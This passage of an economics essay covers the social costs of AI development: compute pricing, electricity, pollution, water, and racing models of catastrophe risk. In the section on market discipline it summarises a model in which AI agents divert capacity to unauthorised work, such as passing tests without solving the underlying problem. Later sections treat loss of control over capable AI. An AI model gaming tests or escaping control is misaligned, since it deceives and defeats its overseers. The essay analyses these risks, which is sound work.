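*The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft about two competing AI laboratories, uses the same formula. In its model, household spending stays constant because everyday tasks need reliability only up to a certain level. Businesses keep paying for more reliability because it lets AI take on longer and more valuable tasks, so the laboratories keep training.

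| Units used for training | Price | Training bill | Units left for others | Chip owners' revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 40 | 200 |
| 90 | 8 | 720 | 10 | 800 |

When training grows from 20 units of computing power to 60, the price per unit doubles and the training bill rises by 100. Chip owners' revenue rises by the same amount, so the extra spending is a transfer to them. The real loss is the 40 units that other customers no longer get. Those customers valued the first unit they gave up at 1 and the last at 2, and the total loss is about 55.

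When training grows by half, from 60 units of computing power to 90, its bill grows sixfold. Reported spending on AI can therefore rise much faster than the computing power it buys. A laboratory that owns its chips still bears the real cost of using them, because it could have rented them to someone else.

When extra demand raises the price of computing power, a merged industry's cost is a particularly bad guide to the social cost. When training takes 60 units, one more raises the price by about 0.05. If two laboratories rent 30 units each, the one that adds a unit pays 2 for it and 1.5 more for the units it already rents, or 3.5 in total. A merged laboratory would pay 2 + 3 = 5. Society gives up only the 2 that the unit was worth to another customer. Both the separate laboratories and the merged one therefore have too little reason to rent more units in this example, because they treat higher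 payments to chip owners as a cost. When extra demand causes delays instead, the merged company's cost is the better guide, because the time developers lose is not a payment to anyone else.

This assumes that the supply of chips is fixed. If high prices lead manufacturers to build more factories, part of the extra spending pays for real labour and materials. Owners with market power might hold back capacity to keep the price up, which would be a loss to society. *The Power Game* leaves open whether the owners' extra income is a transfer or a distortion.

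### Household electricity bills

Data centres can raise or lower electricity prices. A grid has large fixed costs, which its customers share. Suppose these costs are 100 and customers use 100 units of power. If a data centre adds 25 units of demand and needs no new lines, the fixed charge falls from 1.00 to 0.80 per unit. Existing customers save 20, which the data centre now pays. This is also a transfer, and it benefits households.

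In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that data centres slightly lowered American household electricity rates from 2015 to 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore use the 1947 interstate highway plan to help predict where data centres went, since fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways and data centres follow the cables. They argue that the plan should have no other link to today's electricity prices once they control for population and economic output.

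They find that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowers household rates by 3.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 12.1). For 2019 to 2024 alone, the fall is 1.7 percent (0.6 to 3.4). The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor over the full period, although the intervals allow for that. An ordinary regression that follows each state over time finds a fall of only 0.3 percent. The evidence against a large past increase in rates is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sizeable fall.

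American electricity demand hardly grew for much of that decade, and data centres added 21.3 gigawatts of capacity nationwide. Developers have announced 38.9 gigawatts in Texas alone by 2030. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulate what happens if all 371 of those projects go ahead. In the main case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, which adds $16.40 to the monthly bill of a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather is used.

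Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the 1.64-cent increase for households. Much of this is a transfer to power-plant owners, because households pay more for electricity they would have bought anyway. The other 0.52 cents pays for transmission equipment, a real cost of computing power that households bear instead of developers. If data centres were exempt from transmission costs, the total household increase would be 1.87 cents.

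The size of the effect also depends on how many projects go ahead. The wholesale part is 0.67 cents with a quarter of the announced demand, 0.71 with half, 0.76 with three quarters and 1.12 with all of it. The last quarter of demand adds about seven times as much as the third. A company that studied only its own project could conclude that it would barely affect prices, but whether that was correct would depend on what its rivals built.

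The past may already be a poor guide. Zhou and colleagues report that data centres were the main cause of a record rise in 2025/26 capacity prices in PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States. Capacity prices are what generators receive for being available when demand peaks. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. A disappointing AI boom could also reverse it, since a utility that had built for data centres that never came would have to recover the money from its other customers. Data centres used 4.5 percent of American electricity in 2024, and projections for 2030 range from 9 to 17 percent.

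### Waiting for a grid connection

A data centre's location on the grid can matter more than its size. In the Texas simulation, adding 5 gigawatts of data centres near Houston without new infrastructure leaves 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a season. The same addition at Childress, a rural town in the north-west of the state, leaves 18,700 gigawatt-hours unmet.

If all 38.9 gigawatts connected and nobody built anything new, unmet demand would equal 9.5 to 13.4 percent of the demand the grid served. Building both power plants and transmission lines could supply everyone for about $4.5 billion a year. Adding only power plants and batteries would cost $16.7 billion a year and still leave local shortages, because the existing lines could not carry enough power to the data centres.

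Grid operators are unlikely to connect customers they cannot supply, so developers facing these limits mostly have to wait in a queue. A project that joins the queue can delay the ones behind it, and this delay is the cost *h* in the formula. Separate companies have reason to apply early and submit many applications, whereas a merged industry would have reason to connect its most valuable projects first.

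A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own power. *Data centers are hotbeds of health risks*, from the American energy non-profit EESI, explains that companies can install gas turbines in less than two years. These turbines run day and night, unlike emergency diesel generators, which run only during tests and power cuts. They save the developer time and free a place in the queue, but people downwind breathe the pollution. In the Texas simulation, building gas plants beside the data centres cuts the household increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, counting electricity costs but not any damage to health.

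### Pollution

In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) estimates that data centres' electricity use causes about $25 billion in damage a year, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, covers about 2,800 data centres operating in 2025. Muller estimates the pollution local grids produce to supply them, then the resulting risk of early death, and converts that risk into dollars. Muller values greenhouse gases at the *social cost of carbon*, an estimate of the worldwide economic damage from each extra ton emitted.

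A 4.5 percent share of American electricity implies that these data centres used roughly 200 terawatt-hours in the year. At that level, the damage comes to about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 5 to 17 cents. That is as much as many large customers pay for the power itself. But electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI computing, since most of the money goes on chips and buildings. The $25 billion equals about 3 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. A developer that had to pay for this damage would have a strong reason to look for cleaner power, but a weaker reason to train fewer models.

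TechBriefly's *data center pollution costs could hit 25 billion as energy needs soar* (2026) puts AI's share of the damage in Muller's study at $3.7 billion. The March 2026 survey estimate of American users' yearly gain from AI tools, $172 billion, is more than 40 times as large. Muller also considers AI's damage small next to its potential productivity gains. Both comparisons use totals, however, and the next data centre might add much pollution and very little benefit to users. Planned expansion could raise total damage by up to 85 percent, or about $21 billion a year.

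The 12 cents is also an average. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, point out that data centres' large, nearly constant demand changes which power plants run. An extra data centre that keeps an old coal plant open does far more harm than the average, while one that pays for a new wind farm may do far less.

Estimates for single sites show that the harm can be local. Researchers at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, working with a Virginia environmental group, estimated that one data centre in Loudoun County with its own gas turbines causes $53 million to $99 million of health damage a year. However, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines, so a state regulator might count only part of the harm.

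One of the more doubtful estimates is a study's figure of $220 million to $300 million for the health cost of backup generators in Northern Virginia. The blogger Masley, in *a crash course on us air pollution*, finds it hard to believe and compares it with the $1.2 billion in local tax revenue that the area's two biggest data-centre counties generate each year. But tax revenue is a transfer, so the comparison cannot show whether the health estimate is right. A better test is how many hours the generators run, since they are usually switched off and the estimate depends heavily on the hours assumed.

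*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites a widely repeated estimate that data centres cause 2.5 to 3.7 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. This estimate also looks too high. According to International Energy Agency data in *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Even if all of it came from a grid as carbon-intensive as China's, generating it would have produced about 255 million tons of carbon dioxide, around half a percent of the global total. Making the chips and buildings adds emissions, but probably not enough to reach the cited estimate.

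### Water

Muller's estimate leaves out water, whose cost depends on when a data centre uses it. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, and they need the most water on hot days, when demand from other customers is also highest. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) examines the effect on public water systems.

Suppose a town can supply 10 million gallons of water a day and its residents use 9 million on the hottest day of the year. The town can supply a data centre that uses another million that day. A second one of the same size forces it to build pumps and pipes that it needs for only a few days a year. Neither company's yearly water use would reveal this cost, and if the town spreads it over all its customers, residents pay most of it. The second company could cool its servers without evaporation, but that usually takes more electricity, so it may reduce the strain on the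 water supply while increasing air pollution.

### Competition and the source of power

Gui and Dai study how competition between developers affects the carbon intensity of AI's growth. In the basic model, a government decides how much renewable capacity to provide, and a single developer then chooses how capable to make its AI. Renewable power is cheaper but limited, so the developer burns fossil fuel for the rest.

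If the market value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy it requires, the developer tends to go to the frontier, the highest capability available. In a case based on American data, a frontier system is worth $109 billion and needs 325.6 terawatt-hours. Powering it entirely with fossil fuels would cost about $29 billion, so the developer builds it whatever the government does, and renewables supply 0.6 percent of the power. In a case based on Chinese data, a frontier system is worth $34 billion, and powering it entirely with fossil fuels would cost $42 billion. The developer reaches the frontier only by using renewables, which supply about 72 percent of the power.

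Climate damage can entrench the use of fossil power. More capable AI helps people adapt to a warmer climate, for example through better forecasts, so a government facing more damage has more reason to support frontier AI and tolerate its emissions. Gui and Dai call this an "adaptation trap". If AI's energy needs grow faster than its market value, the developer is more sensitive to energy costs, and greater climate damage can instead lead the government to build enough renewables to power all AI.

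With two developers, each has a smaller share of the market and earns less from additional capability, so both respond more to the price of energy. A market of low value supports only one developer. In a market of middling value, at least one of the two runs entirely on renewable power. In a very valuable market, above $170.5 billion in the American case, profits are high enough for both to reach the frontier on fossil power.

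Gui and Dai consider $170.5 billion plausible because AI investment in the United States reached $286 billion in 2025. But investment is a doubtful measure of market value in a race, since companies also invest to take customers from each other. Gui and Dai acknowledge other weaknesses in the calibration. They estimate how quickly value rises with capability from only three yearly observations per region, and other methods can reverse the results for China and the European Union, though not for the United States.

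Competition has the opposite effect on effort in the contest models, where total spending rises with the number of rivals. Those models hold the prize fixed, whereas here competition lowers prices and so shrinks the prize. The finding also concerns the source of the power, so two developers that both use some renewables could still burn more fossil fuel in total than one developer would.

### When total capacity raises wages and risk

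The costs described so far come from running computers, whatever the computers do. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* adds a cost that depends on what AI agents do with them. In its model, imperfectly controlled AI agents divert part of their capacity to unauthorised work, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The probability of an event that destroys part of everyone's income rises with the total capacity diverted across the economy.

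Investors ignore their effect on wages and on this shared risk because each firm is too small to change either noticeably. When all firms install more computing power, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable because it needs workers, so agents divert more. The added risk of a common loss then reduces the profit that firms can expect to keep from useful work, which encourages still more diversion.

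In the main example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for society. At 1 unit, the marginal cost of capacity is 0.200, but its marginal benefit to society is only 0.141. People would be better off if every firm cut back a little, but a firm that cut back alone would lose profit and hardly change the risk.

This result holds when agents divert some capacity and the feedback through risk is not too strong. If an extra unit of diversion raises risk enough to cause more than one further unit, the result reverses and a small increase in capacity helps. If firms commit to hiring workers before agents allocate capacity, the wage effect disappears but the risk effects remain. If owners could prevent all diversion, their choices would match the planner's.

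A single owner of all the firms would correct only part of the error. In one of the model's examples, workers receive 40 percent of income, so the owner would count only the 60 percent of a common loss that comes out of profits. The owner would also count higher wages as a cost, whereas the planner treats them as a transfer to workers and counts only the diversion they cause as a loss.

More AI capacity can be good for society when the economy has two sectors, say one that makes software and one that makes devices that need it. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The higher price gives the agents in software firms more reason to do useful work.

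In the numerical example, agents divert 61 percent of capacity in the first sector and 0.25 percent in the second. Expanding the second sector slightly reduces total diversion and makes people better off, while expanding the first increases diversion and makes them worse off. Expanding the second sector raises welfare in 25 of 27 versions of the example but reduces total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 versions where welfare rises, the gain in production outweighs the added risk. The benefit from lower diversion disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. A planner therefore has to know which sector will use new capacity, which complicates any charge on computing power.

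If every firm checks its agents' work more carefully, useful production grows and wages rise, which partly restores the reason to divert. In the one-sector model, moving a little money from capacity to checking works better, because useful output stays about the same while diversion and risk fall.

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy. As a rough substitute, the study asked four language models for plausible values. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1.0 to 6.6 percent of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Two of their more pessimistic scenarios imply chances of about 68 and 83 percent. These answers are guesses, and the low level of diversion is mostly the language models' assumption.

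## Catastrophe risk shared by all developers

Pollution and higher electricity bills fall mostly on people outside the AI industry, but a catastrophe, such as an irreversible loss of control over a very capable AI system, would ruin the developers too. Each company therefore has a strong reason to be careful, but it still takes too much risk because it considers only its own losses, not those of its rivals or the public.

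Suppose a step raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The catastrophe would cost each of three developers 1,000 and everyone else 20,000. The step earns 2 in new profit, and users gain nothing beyond what they pay for.

| Whose loss counts | Expected loss | Value of the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own | 1 | +1 |
| All three developers' | 3 | −1 |
| Everyone's | 23 | −21 |

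The developer takes the step. An agreement among all three developers would stop it, but the same agreement would allow a step that earns 4 even though society loses 19 on it. The *hazard externality* is the part of the added danger that falls on others, here 22 of the 23.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm every player equally. It contrasts this with the usual externality, in which a third party suffers all the harm. The players in the model race anyway, even when the catastrophe becomes more likely. A developer that expects its rivals to take the same risk also expects to gain little safety by holding back.

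### How danger builds up in Gan's model

Gan quantifies the problem with a model of a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses one research share, the fraction of its computing power that goes to capabilities, for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5 percent.

Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers choose. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, but AI also speeds up research on its own successors. By the end of the period, a given amount of computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. When developers put 50 percent into capabilities, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

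If the research share is *x* percent, the period lasts *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*)

Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the period only from 18 to 22.1 months. Even at 0.06 percent, the period lasts 69 months, less than four times as long as at 50 percent, because growing computing power makes up for the tiny share.

One month of safety research produces knowledge that removes 8.3 percent of the danger from every later system, and a year of it removes about 64 percent.

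The danger itself has two parts, which Bostrom distinguished in 2014. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as people remain exposed to it. A *step risk* comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. In Gan's model, state hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and step hazard comes from training a stronger one:

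Hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × fraction of danger that safety knowledge has not removed

Both kinds rise steeply with capability, so three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last 3 months.

The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. At full speed, *H* is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent.

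### What one more month is worth

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer. When all developers run at full speed, stretching the takeoff period by a month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through added safety knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure.

The net saving, *M*, is about 8.3 percent a month. If every developer took an extra month, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

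*M* shrinks as developers slow down, because less danger remains for another month of delay to remove. Whoever sets the pace should keep slowing until *M* has fallen to the loss from a month of delay, a loss that depends on who decides.

### Three stopping points

In Gan's model, each developer that reaches the end safely owns a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Gan assumes the prize is worth 3*B*. If *B* is 1 and three developers reach the end safely, each has a business worth 1 and a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 3, for an expected value of 2.

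Under a common rule, all developers use the same research share. A month of delay means that their money arrives a month later, which costs the monthly discount rate *r*. Nobody's chance of the prize changes. The rule that maximises their joint profit therefore slows them until

*M* = *r*

Now suppose the *N* developers choose separately but a lottery awards the prize. A developer that delays by itself still loses *r*, but it reduces only its own contribution to the danger, which is 1/*N* of the total. It stops slowing when *M*/*N* = *r*, or

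*M* = *Nr*

In the race, a developer that delays also loses some of its chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much speed matters to winning. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so arriving a month late lowers a developer's chance from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. With a prize of 3, that reduces the developer's expected value of 2 by about 0.05, or 2.5 percent.

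The general formula for this loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Here π is 3/6, or 0.5. The developer stops slowing when *M*/*N* equals *r* plus this loss. Multiplying by *N* gives

*M* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With *N* = 3 and *r* = 0.25 percent a month, the threshold is 0.25 percent under a common rule, 0.75 percent without a prize for speed, and 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent in the race. Racing developers reject any month of delay that would save less than 8.25 percent, 33 times the threshold they would choose together.

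| Who sets the pace | Stops slowing when *M* is | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing developers | 8.25% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule cuts the danger this much only if developers can wait more than four extra years. If a foreign rival limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule sets the research share at 7.7 percent and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

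### How much of the gap the prize explains

Racing raises the probability of a catastrophe to 75 percent, which is 69 percentage points higher than under a common rule. Removing the prize for speed before making any other change lowers it to 12 percent, so by this measure the race for commercial leadership accounts for 91 percent of the increase.

Gan also tries removing the hazard externality first, by making each developer count all the danger its own research adds. The prize still rewards speed. Developers now use 3.1 percent of their computing power for research, and the probability falls to 33 percent. Removing the prize next closes the remaining 27 points, which is only 39 percent of the total gap.

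The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counted all the danger from its own research would stop at 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 percent a month, where the 2.5 comes from the prize. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs three times the saving to accept the same delay, or 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent. Removing either force removes most of the effect. Neither order is the correct one, but the average over the two, 65 percent, is a convenient summary.

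Gan finds that immediately publishing all capabilities research would remove both forces, while restraint by one developer or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement from September 2026, would leave most of the race in place.

### More developers

Each additional developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. Whether it also adds danger depends on how total hazard is assumed to change with the number of developers. In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many developers there are, so as the number grows, each one contributes less to the hazard and has even less reason to slow down.

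Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the total hazard with three developers. The threshold becomes 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π. The threshold peaks at three developers, because the fixed prize makes up a smaller share of the industry's value as more developers join. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Developers | Threshold, total hazard fixed | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe | Threshold, hazard per developer fixed |
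| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5% a month |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 7.5% |

In the second version, a fourth developer slows the others slightly, but not enough to cancel the danger it adds. If all four used 50 percent for research, the probability would be 84 percent. Gan finds that the total danger rises with each developer added, from one to five.

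This version also shows a weakness of the common rule as a benchmark, since the rule makes every developer do the same thing. One developer working alone at full speed would create a 37 percent risk of catastrophe, half the risk created by three. A planner might therefore prefer fewer projects to slower ones, although relying on a single project has its own dangers, since it could fail or abuse its position.

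The model gives each new developer a full supply of computing power. In reality, a newcomer would compete with the others for scarce chips, which would slow all of them somewhat. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whom Gan cites, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more developers and find that a larger share goes to speed.

### Inputs that Gan chose

The model's inputs of 75 percent and 18 months come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offers the numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Its example also has three companies and a system of outside risk assessment that lowers the danger to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that this system works like a 12-month pause and uses the 40 percent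 to work out how productive safety research must be.

Gan also assumes that racing developers put 50 percent of their computing power into capabilities, then chooses κ so that the race produces this share. At that share, *M* is 8.25 percent a month. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points, and Gan attributes the other 7.5 to the prize. This method attributes those 7.5 points to the prize even if developers actually race because they fear a foreign rival or think the danger is small.

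The second possibility matters a great deal. If full speed carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, *M* at a 50 percent research share would be only 0.63 percent a month. This is below 0.75 percent, the level at which developers stop slowing down even without a prize for speed, so they would go at least as fast as in the main scenario with no contest.

Gan finds that this happens whenever the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. In surveys, AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous.

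Gan therefore repeats the analysis with a probability of 25 percent:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| *M* when developers race | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Research share without a prize for speed | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Part of the gap the prize explains, removed first | 91% | 69% |
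| Part of the gap the prize explains, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the second column, the risk is still 21 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule, but the hazard externality now explains more of the difference than the prize does. The finding that separate developers go too fast for their own joint interest is therefore much more robust than any estimate of how much of the excess speed commercial rivalry causes.

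The attribution also depends on the discount rate. Gan's rate of 0.25 percent a month is 3 percent a year, which is low for a company. At 12 percent a year, *r* would be 1 percent a month and *Nr* would be 3 percent. The prize would then have to account for only 5.25 of the 8.25, and developers acting together would also choose a faster pace.

### How sensitive the race is

The results depend heavily on how much a head start counts. If it counts for half as much, racing developers cut research from 50 to 8 percent and the probability of a catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it counts for twice as much, they put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research, and the probability rises to 81 percent. No one has measured how much a head start in AI is worth, so the model cannot predict a real developer's speed.

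The results change less when Gan doubles the takeoff period to 36 months and refits the model. A common rule then stretches the period to 84 months and lowers the probability from 75 to 4 percent. With a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers settle on a research share of 50 percent. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and developers avoid more of the danger by speeding up. If κ stays at 0.075, developers go as fast as they can.

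Better safety research leads developers to move faster. If safety research were 25 percent more productive, the probability of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing developers would raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research to 61 percent, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. Requiring developers to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety also leads them to do more capability research. They raise its share to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent.

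*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the related worry that spreading safety techniques among selfish actors may not always reduce the risk. In Gan's examples, the techniques still reduce it, but the faster race offsets about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

The assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months is hardest to defend on the slow path. Over 69 months, computing power would grow about 2,900-fold. Developers might struggle to pay for that while their models hardly improved. If they bought less, they would take much longer to reach the same capability with a research share of 0.06 percent.

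Developers in the model also choose one research share and never react to their rivals. In models where they can react, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers can slow down together without a common rule.

### Whether joint profit is a good guide for society

The common rule is a joint-profit benchmark, so it leaves out users' gains, which favor moving sooner, and the public's losses, which favor waiting. A planner who included both would compare the value everyone would lose from a month of delay with the value a catastrophe would destroy. Dividing the first by the second gives a threshold for *M*.

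Bostrom's planner has a threshold close to the common rule's. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 0.2 percent of them die each month. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by more than that.

By the same reasoning, the racing threshold of 8.25 percent would suit a population with an average of one year left to live. The 1.7 percent threshold in Gan's 25 percent case would suit people with about five years left.

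A planner who expects AI to bring wealth but no medical breakthrough would go even more slowly. Suppose a completed takeoff doubles the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. A month of delay then costs each person about $3,300, while a catastrophe costs each person a life valued at $10 million. This planner's threshold is therefore about 0.03 percent a month, less than a seventh of the threshold that maximises joint profit.

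All three calculations are rough, and they cannot show that Gan's account of the danger is right. But if it is, they suggest that the race is too fast for society as well as for the developers.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an extinction risk that grows with consumption. As in Jones's work, the risk a planner would tolerate depends on *γ*. If *γ* is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. If *γ* is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and faster growth increases the risk it will accept.

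Users might gain or lose from a slower takeoff. Under the common rule, they would get nearly 95 percent of the computing power instead of 45 percent, but they would wait years for the most capable models. Developers in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so the model does not capture this tradeoff.

### Cases in which delay adds danger

In Gan's main scenario, delay reduces the risk of catastrophe because future systems are much more dangerous than present ones and safety knowledge grows quickly. Without either condition, delay can make a catastrophe more likely.

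Suppose AI systems carry a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each month, whatever their capability, and the risk ends when the takeoff period does. Without safety progress, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent for an 18-month takeoff and 45 percent for a 30-month takeoff. Even if safety research cuts the monthly risk by 8.3 percent each month, the longer takeoff is still more dangerous, at 19 percent against 17. The research lowers the risk, but the extra months add exposure without making any later period safer.

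The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the case in which safety research achieves nothing. If regulators then limited capabilities research to 7.7 percent of computing power, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the probability of a catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points. Developers would take the same steps in capability but spend longer at each level.

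Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly finds that people gain little by waiting when safety improves very slowly. Very fast improvement also favours an early launch, because the danger soon becomes small. The longest worthwhile delays occur when safety improves at an intermediate rate.

The timing of a pause matters as well. While development stops, step hazard disappears but state hazard continues. Gan calculates the benefit of a short pause, per month, as

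(monthly growth of safety knowledge × hazard still ahead) − current state hazard

At the beginning of the takeoff period, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as development continues and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the existing system is very dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Just before the end of the period, a month without further development would carry a chance of catastrophe of over 40 percent.

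That result relies on the assumption that the danger ends once the most capable AI exists. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late in the period also protects everyone afterwards, so a late pause can be worthwhile.

AI Futures Project considers late delay the most valuable, because more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2, but the gain is modest. The pause lowers the probability from 75 percent to 27 percent instead of 30 percent.

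Computing power that grows during a pause can lower or raise the probability of a catastrophe, depending on when the pause starts. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points, because the added computing power lets developers move through the most dangerous levels faster afterwards. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability.

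The benefit of catching up depends on a jump in capability being equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. If sudden jumps are more dangerous, the unused computing power becomes a threat. AI Futures Project warns that this computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

Gan's model also leaves out the dangers from other technologies that Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise, which people still face during a delay. According to Bostrom's summary, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* recommends waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of this background danger. For example, if other catastrophes have a 0.2 percent chance of occurring each year, waiting another year is worthwhile if the chance of a safe launch rises from 90 to 91 percent, but not if it rises only to 90.1 percent.

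## When rivals stop and when they keep racing

Real companies can watch a rival slow down and then decide whether to slow down too, unlike the developers in Gan's model. Their choice depends on how the danger of the next step compares with what they would earn from it.

Suppose two firms each advance one level of technology a year until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profit rises at a rate of 0.10 per level of its own progress (about 10 percent) and falls at a rate of 0.06 per level of its rival's. The hazard of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever is 0.01 times the level of the more advanced firm, or about 6 percent a year at level 6. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard ends, and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

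The table compares stopping now with racing for four more levels. It shows each firm's expected long-run profit as a multiple of its profit at the starting level, allowing for the chance that a disaster reduces that profit to zero. It omits profit earned on the way.

| Starting level | Both stop | One stops, the other continues | Both continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.00 each | 0.57 for the one that stops, 1.08 for the other | 0.85 each |
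| 12 | 1.00 each | 0.45 for the one that stops, 0.85 for the other | 0.67 each |

At level 6, the firms are in the same position as the two rival countries earlier. Both continue and end up with 0.85, although they could have had 1, and each would gain by breaking a promise to stop. At level 12, a firm still prefers to continue if its rival does, since stopping alone would not remove the danger, but it prefers to stop if its rival stops. Each firm then only needs to be confident that the other will stop.

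### Where competition stops

The switch from one situation to the other comes at level 10. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, derive the condition behind it. A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue as long as

proportional gain in profit from advancing > hazard

The left side is the percentage by which advancing raises all of the firm's future profit, and the right side is the probability of a disaster that would destroy all of that profit. The discount rate drops out because it affects the gain and the loss equally. In the example, the two sides are equal when 0.10 = 0.01 × 10.

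If each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium (a pair of plans where neither firm would do better by changing only its own) goes past level 10. Once one firm has stopped at level 10, the other gains nothing by going further alone, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race there by stopping first. Continuing would leave that firm worse off even if its rival stood still, and worse off again if the rival also advanced.

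The race also cannot end before level 10. If one firm stops at level 4, the other still gains 0.10 per level against a hazard of 0.04, so it goes on to level 10. Without a disaster, the firm that stopped would earn 0.82 times its original profit and its rival 2.14 times. The race could end early only if both stopped at exactly the same moment, but then each would gain by going on a little longer.

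In general, the argument gives a range of stopping levels. The upper end is where a firm at the same level as its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop. The lower end is where a monopolist would stop, or a firm whose rival never left level zero. Both ends are 10 here because the rival's level does not change the 0.10.

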